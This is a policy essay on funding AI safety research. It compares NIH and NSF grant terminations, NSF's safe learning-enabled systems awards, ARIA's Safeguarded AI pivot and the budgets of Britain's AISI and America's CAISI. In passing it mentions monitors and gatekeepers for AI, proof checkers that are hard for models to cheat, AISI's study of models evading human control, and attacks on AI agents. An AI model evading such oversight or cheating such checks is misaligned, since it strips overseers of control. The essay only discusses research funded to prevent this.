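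A change in how NIH pays its grants made it even harder for new applicants to get funding. NIH had usually paid multi-year grants one year at a time, but in 2025 the administration told it to pay more of them in full upfront. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that NIH's spending had largely caught up with the previous year's by the end of the fiscal year, but that it had funded about 3,500 fewer grants than its average over the previous decade. At the National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, the success rate fell from roughly 1 in 10 to 1 in 25.

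A simple example shows why paying in advance has this effect. An agency with an annual budget of 100 supports four-year grants costing 1 a year each. It normally starts 25 grants every year and spends the other 75 on grants from earlier years. If it suddenly has to pay for new grants in full, the 75 is still committed, and the remaining 25 covers only about 6 new grants at 4 each. The number rises to about 12 in the second year and 19 in the third, and returns to 25 in the fourth. The winners have more security, but the agency has started about 38 fewer grants over the first three years.

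A philanthropist who paid grants in advance to protect grantees from a collapse like FTX's would face the same problem. The best time to start is when the budget is growing, because new money can cover the higher initial cost. Coefficient Giving's budget is growing now, an advantage NIH did not have.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier, and the share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. *Federal science funding cuts push young U.S. researchers to consider moving abroad* (Dolan, 2026) reports a small survey of early-career scientists in which nine in ten worried about their future in research and more than half could not finish their current projects.

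These are large numbers, but many people who consider leaving never do. The comparison with six months earlier also probably relied on respondents' memories, which fear may have distorted. Tham and colleagues found that the share of people without American jobs actually rose by 3 points after an ordinary late renewal. The terminations were far more severe, so their eventual effect should be larger than 3 points, though it could easily be much smaller than 21.

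Evidence about jobs is more limited. Developments Today's *The Scale of Disruption* describes a survey by the health news site STAT of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, in which more than a quarter said they had laid off lab members. Researchers with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to respond. CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* (2026) reports a study that avoids this problem by using NIH records. It found that the agency supported fewer investigators in 2025, but the records can't show whether those who lost support left science or found other funding.

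None of these studies measures the effect on discoveries. Papers often appear years after the work behind them, so those published in 2025 and 2026 mostly reflect older grants. Oliveira and colleagues warn that their data cannot yet establish what the terminations caused. A good study would compare the later output of laboratories that lost grants with that of similar laboratories that kept them. But similar laboratories will be difficult to find, because the government chose its targets partly by subject and university.

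In June 2025 a judge ruled that some NIH grant terminations were discriminatory, and NIH had to restore part of the money. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) describes doctoral students who spent months uncertain as their fellowships went through freezes, appeals and reinstatements. A researcher who gets a grant back after a year may find that their staff have left. Rebecca Fielding-Miller, who led a survey of 941 investigators with terminated grants, worries that researchers who can't or won't change topic will disappear from the field, according to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026).

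The terminations weaken the usual case for public funding of AI safety research. A multi-year award offers little security if a new administration can cancel it because of its subject, and AI policy is at least as political as much of medicine. Unlike the FTX Future Fund's grantees, these researchers could go to court, and Congress could refuse to cut the budget, but both remedies were slow and incomplete. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the president's 2027 budget request again sought deep cuts, of 13 per cent at NIH and 55 per cent at NSF, and that the uncertainty makes long-term research impossible to plan. A team with one public and one private funder would be safer than a team with two funders of the same kind, because an election and a fall in a donor's wealth are unlikely to happen at the same time.

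Sean Eddy's laboratory at Harvard suggests that even computational research can be hard to restart after losing funding. Eddy is a computational biologist, so his work depends much more on people and software than on equipment. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes him walking past the empty desks of his former team. He is 60 and estimates that losing the money set him back by a decade. He would like a younger scientist to take over the laboratory, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

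## Two public research programmes, at NSF and ARIA

Governments decide how much funding security to give researchers when they design a programme. Two public programmes for technical AI safety made opposite choices. NSF selected proposals through expert review and committed money to them for up to four years. Britain's research agency ARIA gave one programme director a budget and the power to change the plan.

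### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, after about a year of negotiation with its private partners, NSF invited proposals on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million in two annual rounds of $10 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, which left NSF to provide $15 million. Good Ventures, also a partner, funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, so its contribution was presumably the same $5 million.

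American universities and non-profits could apply to NSF for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four. Teams that wanted the larger sum had to test their ideas on a real system. NSF expected to make up to five smaller and four larger awards in each round, for a total of at most $10 million.

The first round closed on 26 May, and NSF (2023) announced the awards on 31 October, eight months after the call. That is much faster than the roughly two years an idea may need if Congress has to vote new money for it. Including the negotiation, though, the process took about 20 months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of it.

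Open Philanthropy could watch the review and read the reviewers' anonymised comments, but NSF ran the panels and chose the winners. NSF also barred employees of both partners from taking part in any proposal. These rules protected applicants from a donor's personal preferences, but they also left a donor worried about advanced AI with little influence over which projects received its money.

NSF divided $10.9 million among 11 projects in the first round. Most concerned machines that act in the physical world. Researchers in Virginia set out to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving cars fail. A Princeton team planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to test how learning systems in electricity networks cope with unusual events. Only two projects were mainly about generative AI. Harvard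 researchers wanted mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended, and a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois planned to develop algorithms to check and constrain what such systems produce.

The University of Pennsylvania's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* describes one of the larger projects, which aims to make a robot safe enough to cook pasta and set a table. The researchers specify in formal logic what the robot must do and avoid. They use pictures to show it what a phrase such as "boil water" refers to, and give it ways to recognise when it is uncertain and to check its own work. Finally, they design situations in which the robot is likely to fail, so that its failures happen in a mock kitchen rather than in someone's home.

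Open Philanthropy made its grant because of potential risks from advanced AI, and a cooking robot has little to do with most of those risks. But NSF added three dollars for every one that Open Philanthropy gave. Assuming NSF would not have run the programme otherwise, Open Philanthropy did as well as with its ordinary grants if a quarter of the research was as useful for its purposes as the work those grants fund. Two projects out of 11 is a little under a fifth, but some of the others could also apply to advanced AI, such as a project at Wisconsin on detecting data unlike any a system has encountered before. The partnership was therefore a reasonable use of the money, though not clearly better than an ordinary grant.

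### The programme during the cuts

NSF chose a second group of projects from applications it received by January 2024. The call covered only those two rounds, and NSF has since archived it. In February 2025, Rajeev Alur, who leads the kitchen project, brought many of the grantees and other researchers together for a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that most of the grantees came from control theory, formal methods and research on machines that combine software with physical parts, so the organisers also invited specialists in language models and machine-learning theory. NSF had hoped to create a community of researchers, and the workshop is some evidence that it did. The participants argued that AI safety suits government funding because companies find it hard to make money from it. They proposed a new research agenda,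 but the programme had no further funding rounds to pay for it.

Two months later the Trump administration began ending NSF grants that no longer fitted its priorities. *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025), a notice from the American Educational Research Association, counted more than 1,700 terminations by late May. About 800 were in science education and nearly 300 in the social and economic sciences, so AI research was not the main target. But nearly 200 were part of a general termination at Harvard, which may well have included Harvard's generative AI project. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Funds Are Back. Can Its Scientists Trust the Government Again?* (2025) reports that the university had its federal money back by November, after laboratories had closed and staff had lost their jobs.

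Berkeley was a partner in two of the first 11 projects. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants there, according to Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks terminated grants. NSF alleged that the researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding, and the researchers replied that they had received none. It is unclear whether either safety project was affected. The suspended grants covered so many subjects that choosing a politically safe topic would have offered little protection.

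At least one project seems to have survived. GrantEngine, a website that lists funding opportunities, shows an award supported by NSF and Open Philanthropy for testing safety methods on small self-driving cars, with an end date of July 2027. The award's abstract matches that of a first-round project by researchers in Nebraska and Georgia.

The president's 2027 request to cut NSF's budget by 55 per cent would affect a successor programme more than the awards already made. NSF planned those awards as standard grants, so a smaller appropriation would not automatically shrink them, and the three-year awards from the first round were due to end around autumn 2026. But with less than half its budget, NSF would have much less money for another programme of this kind.

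### How Safeguarded AI is meant to work

ARIA's programme, *Safeguarded AI*, is several times larger, with a budget of £59 million according to its web page. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to build what ARIA called a gatekeeper, an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems, with the kind of numerical safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft.

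An electricity grid shows how such a guarantee could work. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on how much an AI controller may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. An AI system then designs the controller and supplies a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, which is usually much easier than finding it. The engineers still have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not the AI that designed the controller. If the model leaves out a certain kind of storm, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

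The original plan had three parts. One would produce the language and software for writing models and checking certificates. Another would train AI to use these tools. The last would try the approach in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA put the programme under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He could choose teams, move money between parts of the programme and stop any part. An NSF programme officer also has some discretion but uses nearly all of it before the award, whereas Dalrymple could keep changing the plan while some of the money was uncommitted.

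### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part

ARIA intended to spend £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, on the machine-learning part. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then invited those teams and anyone else to compete for a single grant covering the whole agenda, with a deadline of 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

Nobody received the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues shortly before the deadline that they would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but quickly agreed. The chief executive approved the decision in a call.

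Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. A specialised team might therefore have spent years building something AI companies were about to offer anyway.

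ARIA moved the money to the tools. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, also gives a political reason for the wider change of direction. The original plan depended on countries agreeing that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, but ARIA came to think they were unlikely to agree in time. It decided to focus on making society more resilient to AI, starting with software that is harder to attack.

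| Part | Original plan | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software for writing models and checking proofs | Wider scope and the extra £18 million; existing contracts unchanged |
| Machine learning | One grant of £18 million to a non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Mainly physical systems, such as energy networks | Existing projects allowed to finish; planned second round cancelled; new money for cybersecurity |

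ARIA mostly changed its plans for money it had not yet promised to anyone. Teams working on the tools kept their contracts, and teams with early application projects could finish them. This was gentler than the terminations at NSF, and it suggests that a funder that commits money in stages can change direction quickly without breaking many promises.

The competition for the £18 million ended without a winner. If all five teams used their full three and a half months, they spent 17.5 team-months preparing for it. ARIA paid them for this work, but outside applicants who had begun writing proposals got nothing.

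ARIA also took far longer to start the new work than to stop the old. It had allocated all the money for tools by May 2026, about six months after it announced the change, but it accepted proposals for the first cybersecurity projects until 1 July. As of December, it had not announced which teams it would fund. The chosen teams will have about a year before the programme is due to end.

The cancellation looks sensible in hindsight. Ammann cites an experiment in which an AI model working alone rebuilt a 16,000-line software package, a task that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But ARIA's own staff wrote the only detailed accounts of the decision, and nobody can know what the winning team would have achieved. ARIA now also depends more on models whose makers decide who may use them and on what terms.

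Under the new plan, Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's free tools to train their next models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard for a model to cheat. This training could make models more useful for verifying software, but it also risks improving their general reasoning and so speeding up the progress that made ARIA change its plan.

Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, now directs it. A programme that relies so heavily on one person's judgement is vulnerable when that person leaves, but ARIA avoided most of the disruption because Ammann already knew the teams and the research.

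### Ten doublings in three years

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, on METR's tests, the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by the hours the tasks take skilled humans. At that rate, it would double ten times during a three-year grant, making the tasks 1,024 times as long by the end. The table applies the same rate to other periods.

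| Period | Length | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work cycle in ARIA's cybersecurity projects | 8 weeks | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| NSF's first round, from call to awards | 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| A one-year grant | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| A smaller NSF award | 3 years | 10 | 1,024 times |
| A larger NSF award | 4 years | 13.3 | About 10,300 times |

The lower rows of this table are not a sound basis for planning a grant. In November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours. Ten doublings would multiply that by 1,024, to nearly 14 years of full-time work, and METR has no tasks that long to test models on. The doubling rate was also slower when NSF made its awards, so its first grantees have not faced ten doublings in their first three years.

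The rate itself seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. But over three years, a doubling time 10 per cent longer than 3.6 months would give an increase of about 550 times, and one 10 per cent shorter would give about 2,200 times.

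It is more doubtful that the tests represent ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed. If those gaps stayed the same, AI's progress on real work would lag the trend by about a year and a half, and a three-year grant would still span ten doublings. But Naam finds the gap is growing, which would mean fewer doublings in real work.

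METR's tasks are also mostly about software. A robot that has to pour boiling water may improve at a very different rate, so the figure is a better guide for ARIA's programme than for most of NSF's projects. For research on language models and software agents, even half as many doublings would make a detailed three-year plan obsolete.

### Which questions survive better models

ARIA's change of plan suggests a useful test for a research question: whether better AI would replace the work or make it more valuable. A team that trains a model to write proofs is competing with every AI company that wants its models to reason well, but a team that builds a proof checker is in a much stronger position because better models will produce more proofs to check. Work on specifications also becomes more valuable, because once AI can easily write and verify a program, the hard part is deciding exactly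 what the program should do, and people still have to decide that.

Many of NSF's projects pass this test, partly because they concern things that change slowly. An electricity network must survive the same storms whatever model helps to run it. A method for finding situations in which self-driving cars fail can still be applied to next year's software. In the kitchen project, a general-purpose model may soon recognise boiling water without the team's specially chosen pictures, but the researchers would still need to define an unacceptable spill and find out when the robot is likely to cause one.

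Questions about the weaknesses of a particular model become outdated fastest. The workshop participants complained that researchers still design many attacks on language models by hand, and that research on image recognition often studies small artificial changes to a picture when rain and fog are the practical problem. A list of prompts that break one model may be worthless a year later, but a method that finds such prompts automatically could stay useful much longer.

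New questions can also appear in the middle of a grant. In 2023, NSF excluded research on protecting systems against deliberate attackers. Two years later, one of the workshop's four discussion groups was about attacks and defences, including attacks on AI agents that carry out long tasks. The exclusion may have been reasonable when NSF wrote the call, since security research has other sponsors, but it left out a problem that soon became central.

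A research question can remain open after a team's proposed method for answering it has failed. Formal verification gives strong guarantees, but the workshop report describes serious difficulty in applying it to large systems, and much of what people care about is hard to put into a formula. A technique that works for a small robot controller may never work for a large language model. In that case, a long grant is useful only if the team can change methods. This freedom was also an advantage of the Howard Hughes appointments in biomedicine.

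NSF's application rules made such changes harder. Before the work began, each team had to describe its system's learning components, the conditions under which the system would be safe, and a plan for testing it. These requirements kept out vague proposals. NSF could have kept them and still let teams change the model or system under test each year. It would still have committed to people and a question for three years, without tying them to the technology of 2023.

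### Shorter grants and joint calls

Some newer public schemes respond to rapid change with shorter grants. In June 2026, NSF and the US defence research agency DARPA were planning AI Forge, a joint scheme for university AI research. According to Granted AI, a company that helps grant applicants, projects would receive about $750,000 to $3 million for up to one year. The smallest of these grants is close to the maximum for a three-year project in NSF's safety programme. A university could use the money to hire experienced engineers or rent a lot of computing power, but it couldn't use it to promise a new doctoral student a salary until graduation.

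ARIA's rolling call for cybersecurity projects goes further. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they build. ARIA reviews new applications every quarter and may fund none of them, and it can also pause the call or close it early. This arrangement suits work that produces something testable every two months. It would be a poor way to support the mathematical theory behind the tools, and ARIA funds that theory separately.

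Public and private funders have also begun to choose projects together. On 11 June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. The partners are ARIA, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. ARIA takes part through Scaling Trust, a different programme from Safeguarded AI. The call covers what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. Applicants could propose realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, ways for agents to establish identity and trust, or methods of monitoring agents. Britain's Alignment Project also pools public and private money.

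Multi-agent safety is likely to stay relevant for longer than any particular model, since better agents will probably interact more with one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* nonetheless offers short grants, of up to $1 million over one or two years. The whole $10 million would fund ten projects at the maximum amount. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in the autumn.

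Private partners have far more influence here than Open Philanthropy had at NSF. The funders consider applications jointly, and whichever funder pays for a project can add its own conditions. Google DeepMind is therefore helping to choose research on risks that its own products may create. It knows a good deal about those risks, but it also has a commercial interest in which ones researchers examine. ARIA and the two non-profit partners provide some balance if they are willing to fund projects that Google DeepMind would prefer not to fund.

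Two teams that succeed in the same call may also have different degrees of security. Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, and later gifts depend partly on progress. It regards this as an advantage for both sides because it can adapt the terms quickly. However, a university that hires a postdoc for two years on such a grant may have to find the second year's salary elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years in advance only where the law or the university's own rules require it.

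## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Governments can also employ AI safety researchers themselves. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before companies release them, and both work on technical standards. But AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 was about eight times CAISI's, even before a recent increase, so comparing them is a rough test of the claim that appropriations buy capacity.

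### Britain's budget since 2023

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its budget for the financial year 2025/26 was £66 million. The Treasury's June 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 and their capital budgets until 2029/30, according to Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). British government accounts treat most research as capital, so research budgets got the longer period. Parliament must still approve the money every year, but a government with a majority can normally count on that approval. In *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it makes planning easier.

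AISI's share was £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025), the science department to which AISI belonged, planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, 9 per cent less than the £66 million for 2025/26. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the budget for 2029/30 would be worth about 16 per cent less than the one for 2025/26. DSIT meant the money to "maintain current operations", while it planned to raise ARIA's yearly budget from £220 million to £400 million.

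DSIT also said its figures were a guide. It wanted to be able to move some money between years and withdraw it from programmes that underperformed. A four-year public plan can therefore leave the funder a good deal of flexibility, and AISI's funding was less secure than the identical yearly sums made it look.

Sixteen months after the review, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test AI systems, do research and develop technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to pressure on governments after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the hacking of Hugging Face in July prompted the increase, ministers found the money in about three months, whereas NSF took about 20 months to go from first talks with donors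 to awards. This suggests that governments can provide money quickly when ministers are alarmed and an institute already exists to receive it.

HM Treasury did not specify how many years the £120 million covers, which matters for hiring decisions. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. Spread over two years, it would double the budget to £120 million a year, which would then fall by half. AISI could limit the effect of such a fall by spending the extra money on computing instead of permanent staff. Otherwise, it would face problems similar to those biomedical scientists faced after the NIH doubling.

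The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions a larger sum of £500 million from the same Budget. This money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the total is a poor guide to how much AISI will receive.

### Staff, computing and access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs over 100 technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by Britain's AI minister. Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute* lists only about 30, with a budget of £50 million, but these figures probably describe an earlier stage. AISI has recruited senior staff who had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In 2025 its job advertisements offered technical staff up to about £145,000, including a special allowance. AI companies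 pay far more, so AISI has to attract people partly through the work itself. Some of its researchers have left to found a non-profit.

Salaries for these experts probably take up less than half of the budget. Even if each of 100 experts cost £200,000 a year including pensions and office space, the total would be £20 million, a third of the planned £60 million. The rest can pay for policy and operations staff, computing, outside contractors and grants.

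AISI also has priority access to computing resources worth more than £1 billion. The 2025 spending review funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing network for AI research. Computing affects the accuracy of AISI's tests as well as their number. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model with more computing can work longer and try more ways of breaking into a system. Testers who stop it early may conclude that it can't carry out an attack that a criminal with more money could get it to complete.

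AISI concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The institute has an interest in this finding because it needs a large budget, but the same reasoning applies to any tester. A poorly funded institute may therefore underestimate the models it does test, which is worse than testing fewer of them.

The most direct benefit of AISI's work comes from testing models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of ministers' answers to MPs, includes a March answer stating that AISI had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with before releasing their models. The answer does not cover how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether the companies would have found them without AISI.

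A permanent team can also repeat the same measurement for years. The AI Security Institute compares the hacking abilities of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears and before it reaches a model that nobody can withdraw.

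One test, funded by a single grant, could not have shown that the gap was narrowing. But METR has repeated its own tests over a similar period, mostly with donors' money. Repeated testing needs a team that stays together, which either governments or donors can fund.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds research elsewhere through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners, including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. The project was later distributing up to £27 million for foundational research into AI systems that follow people's goals without unintended or harmful behaviour, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

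The project can give up to £1 million to one team, so £27 million would pay for 27 grants of that size. The total is about $36 million, or roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone. Private partners presumably join more for AISI's judgement than for its money. The government pays the salaries of AISI's researchers, who can assess technical proposals. A university mathematician with no contacts among Californian philanthropists may also find it easier to apply to a public programme.

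Pooling money also makes the project less dependent on any one government or donor. However, grantees have less security than AISI's own staff, because a grant from a fixed pool does not guarantee another.

### How Congress pays for CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NIST could spend less than that. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI is worth more than $20 million a year, and its grant to FAR.AI is worth nearly $10 million a year.

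In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorising law sets up a programme, defines its work and usually includes a suggested level of spending, but the programme gets no money until Congress passes a separate appropriation. Congress can appropriate less than the authorised sum, or nothing. It can also pay for an office before any law establishes it, as it did with CAISI.

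Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" for everything CAISI would have to do. He proposed an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure and promised to work on one before the bill went further.

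| Sum | Status | Effect on what CAISI can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | NIST could spend it on CAISI |
| $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | In a bill that one House committee approved | None unless Congress also appropriates the money |
| $100 million a year | Withdrawn amendment | None |
| Budget for fiscal 2027 | Unsettled | Roughly the 2026 level under a continuing resolution |

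The continuing resolution expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Until Congress agrees a budget, CAISI can't safely hire people on the assumption that its money will grow. Even an appropriation may not guarantee the money. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, describes growing concern in Congress that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend approved funds.

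The United States could easily afford a larger institute. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies the bill covers, including NIST. CAISI's $10 million would be about one dollar in 8,000 of that. The statement supports AI research at NIST and other agencies, but mainly to make the country more competitive.

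An institute with a small budget can still run useful tests. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. But with $10 million, CAISI would struggle to run many such tests at once, buy enough computing power for the most demanding ones, and repeat them as models change.

The institutes also differ in more than funding. CAISI is in the same country as most of the leading companies, and it can borrow expertise from other federal agencies with much larger budgets. The comparison supports the claim that appropriations buy capacity, but because of these other differences it can't show how much more CAISI would achieve with AISI's budget. It does show that public bodies don't necessarily have large or predictable budgets.

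### New names and new tasks

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to focus on crime and national security, including cyber-attacks and the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave CAISI its current name and presented the change as a turn away from regulation. CAISI would test models, including those from foreign rivals, for national security risks and make voluntary agreements with companies.

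Neither government needed a new law to change its institute, so both could act quickly. The new names make the change look larger than it was, at least in Britain. AISI still studies whether models could evade human control or pursue aims that nobody gave them, and it launched the Alignment Project five months after the government dropped "safety" from its name. The House bill would rename CAISI again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with the same initials.

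AISI took on more work in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would play a significant part in shaping technical standards, and promised a first list of priorities the same afternoon. On 30 November AISI published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, meanwhile offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A university team that had to apply for a grant could not have started so quickly.

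This speed comes from ministers' freedom to change AISI's work, not from its researchers' freedom to choose it. A philanthropist who gives general support, as Open Philanthropy did to Redwood, interferes much less. AISI has only a little over 100 technical experts, and some of those who write standards for the G20 will have less time for testing and research. The additional £120 million should help, but ministers can announce new tasks faster than AISI can hire and train people to do them.

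Hiring rules also affect how fast the institutes can grow. Pay for most American civil servants is capped at a little under $200,000, which is close to AISI's £145,000 at current exchange rates. Pay limits alone therefore don't explain how Britain built a large team. AISI credits a special structure inside government that lets it "operate like a startup". Obernolte's bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. He proposed removing the limit, but withdrew that amendment too because he didn't know what the right number was.

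A permanent law would make it harder for a future president to abolish CAISI. It would also write into law details that ministers in Britain can change at will. If CAISI needed more experts after a dangerous new model appeared, it might have to wait for Congress to amend the law, even if it had the money to pay them.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham about the pace of AI development on 29 November. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* became public the next day, after he had read parts of it to a committee of MPs. Byrne (2026) reproduces those passages in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain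 how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

They were "highly uncertain" but also believed that AI could, on its current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AISI's primer, published the day after the letter, likewise mentions reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham's official statement was less cautious and described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

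He responded quickly, announcing on 30 November a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement. The principles were that developers should keep AI under human control, tell governments and the public about its risks, let independent experts check their work and make sure that AI does good. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he told the MPs that his decision drew on several conversations, so AISI's letter was only one cause.

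Researchers at a non-profit could have written the same warning and been just as right, but the prime minister would have been much less likely to read it aloud the next day. AISI's budget bought a group of specialists whom the prime minister already trusted, and this may be worth more than many published papers. That trust is also a danger, because a mistaken warning from AISI could spread through the government just as quickly.

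### Elections, legal powers and access

CAISI received its new name and mission less than five months after Donald Trump returned to office, which supports the argument that public funding is exposed to elections. AISI's history supports it less well. A Conservative government founded it, a Labour government under Keir Starmer gave it a four-year budget, and Burnham's Labour government increased that budget and credited Sunak with creating "a global asset".

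AISI has also kept its funding through changes in the departments responsible for AI. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the minister for AI worked in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. CAISI has survived too, and its unanimous support in the US House committee suggests that both American parties want to keep it. Three years is a short record, but so far elections have changed the institutes' work more than they have threatened their existence, though this may not reassure researchers whose subjects ministers dropped.

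Political control also brings accountability. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) rebuked de Zoete after AISI took almost two months to answer a meeting request and then suggested a date when the MPs would be away.

Supporters of public funding reply that donors can't buy legal authority or access to unreleased models. They are right about legal authority, but neither institute has much of it yet. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and work with AISI, but he could not order them to. In the speech, Narayan compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but employed nobody to enforce them. In 1833 it appointed only four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has the opposite problem. It has at least 25 times as many experts as there were inspectors, but no law obliges a company to admit them.

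The British government has promised to legislate wherever necessary. A law on AI testing would achieve little while a new inspectorate spent two years hiring. Because AISI already has trained staff, ministers can put off a decision on new rules and still have people ready to enforce them.

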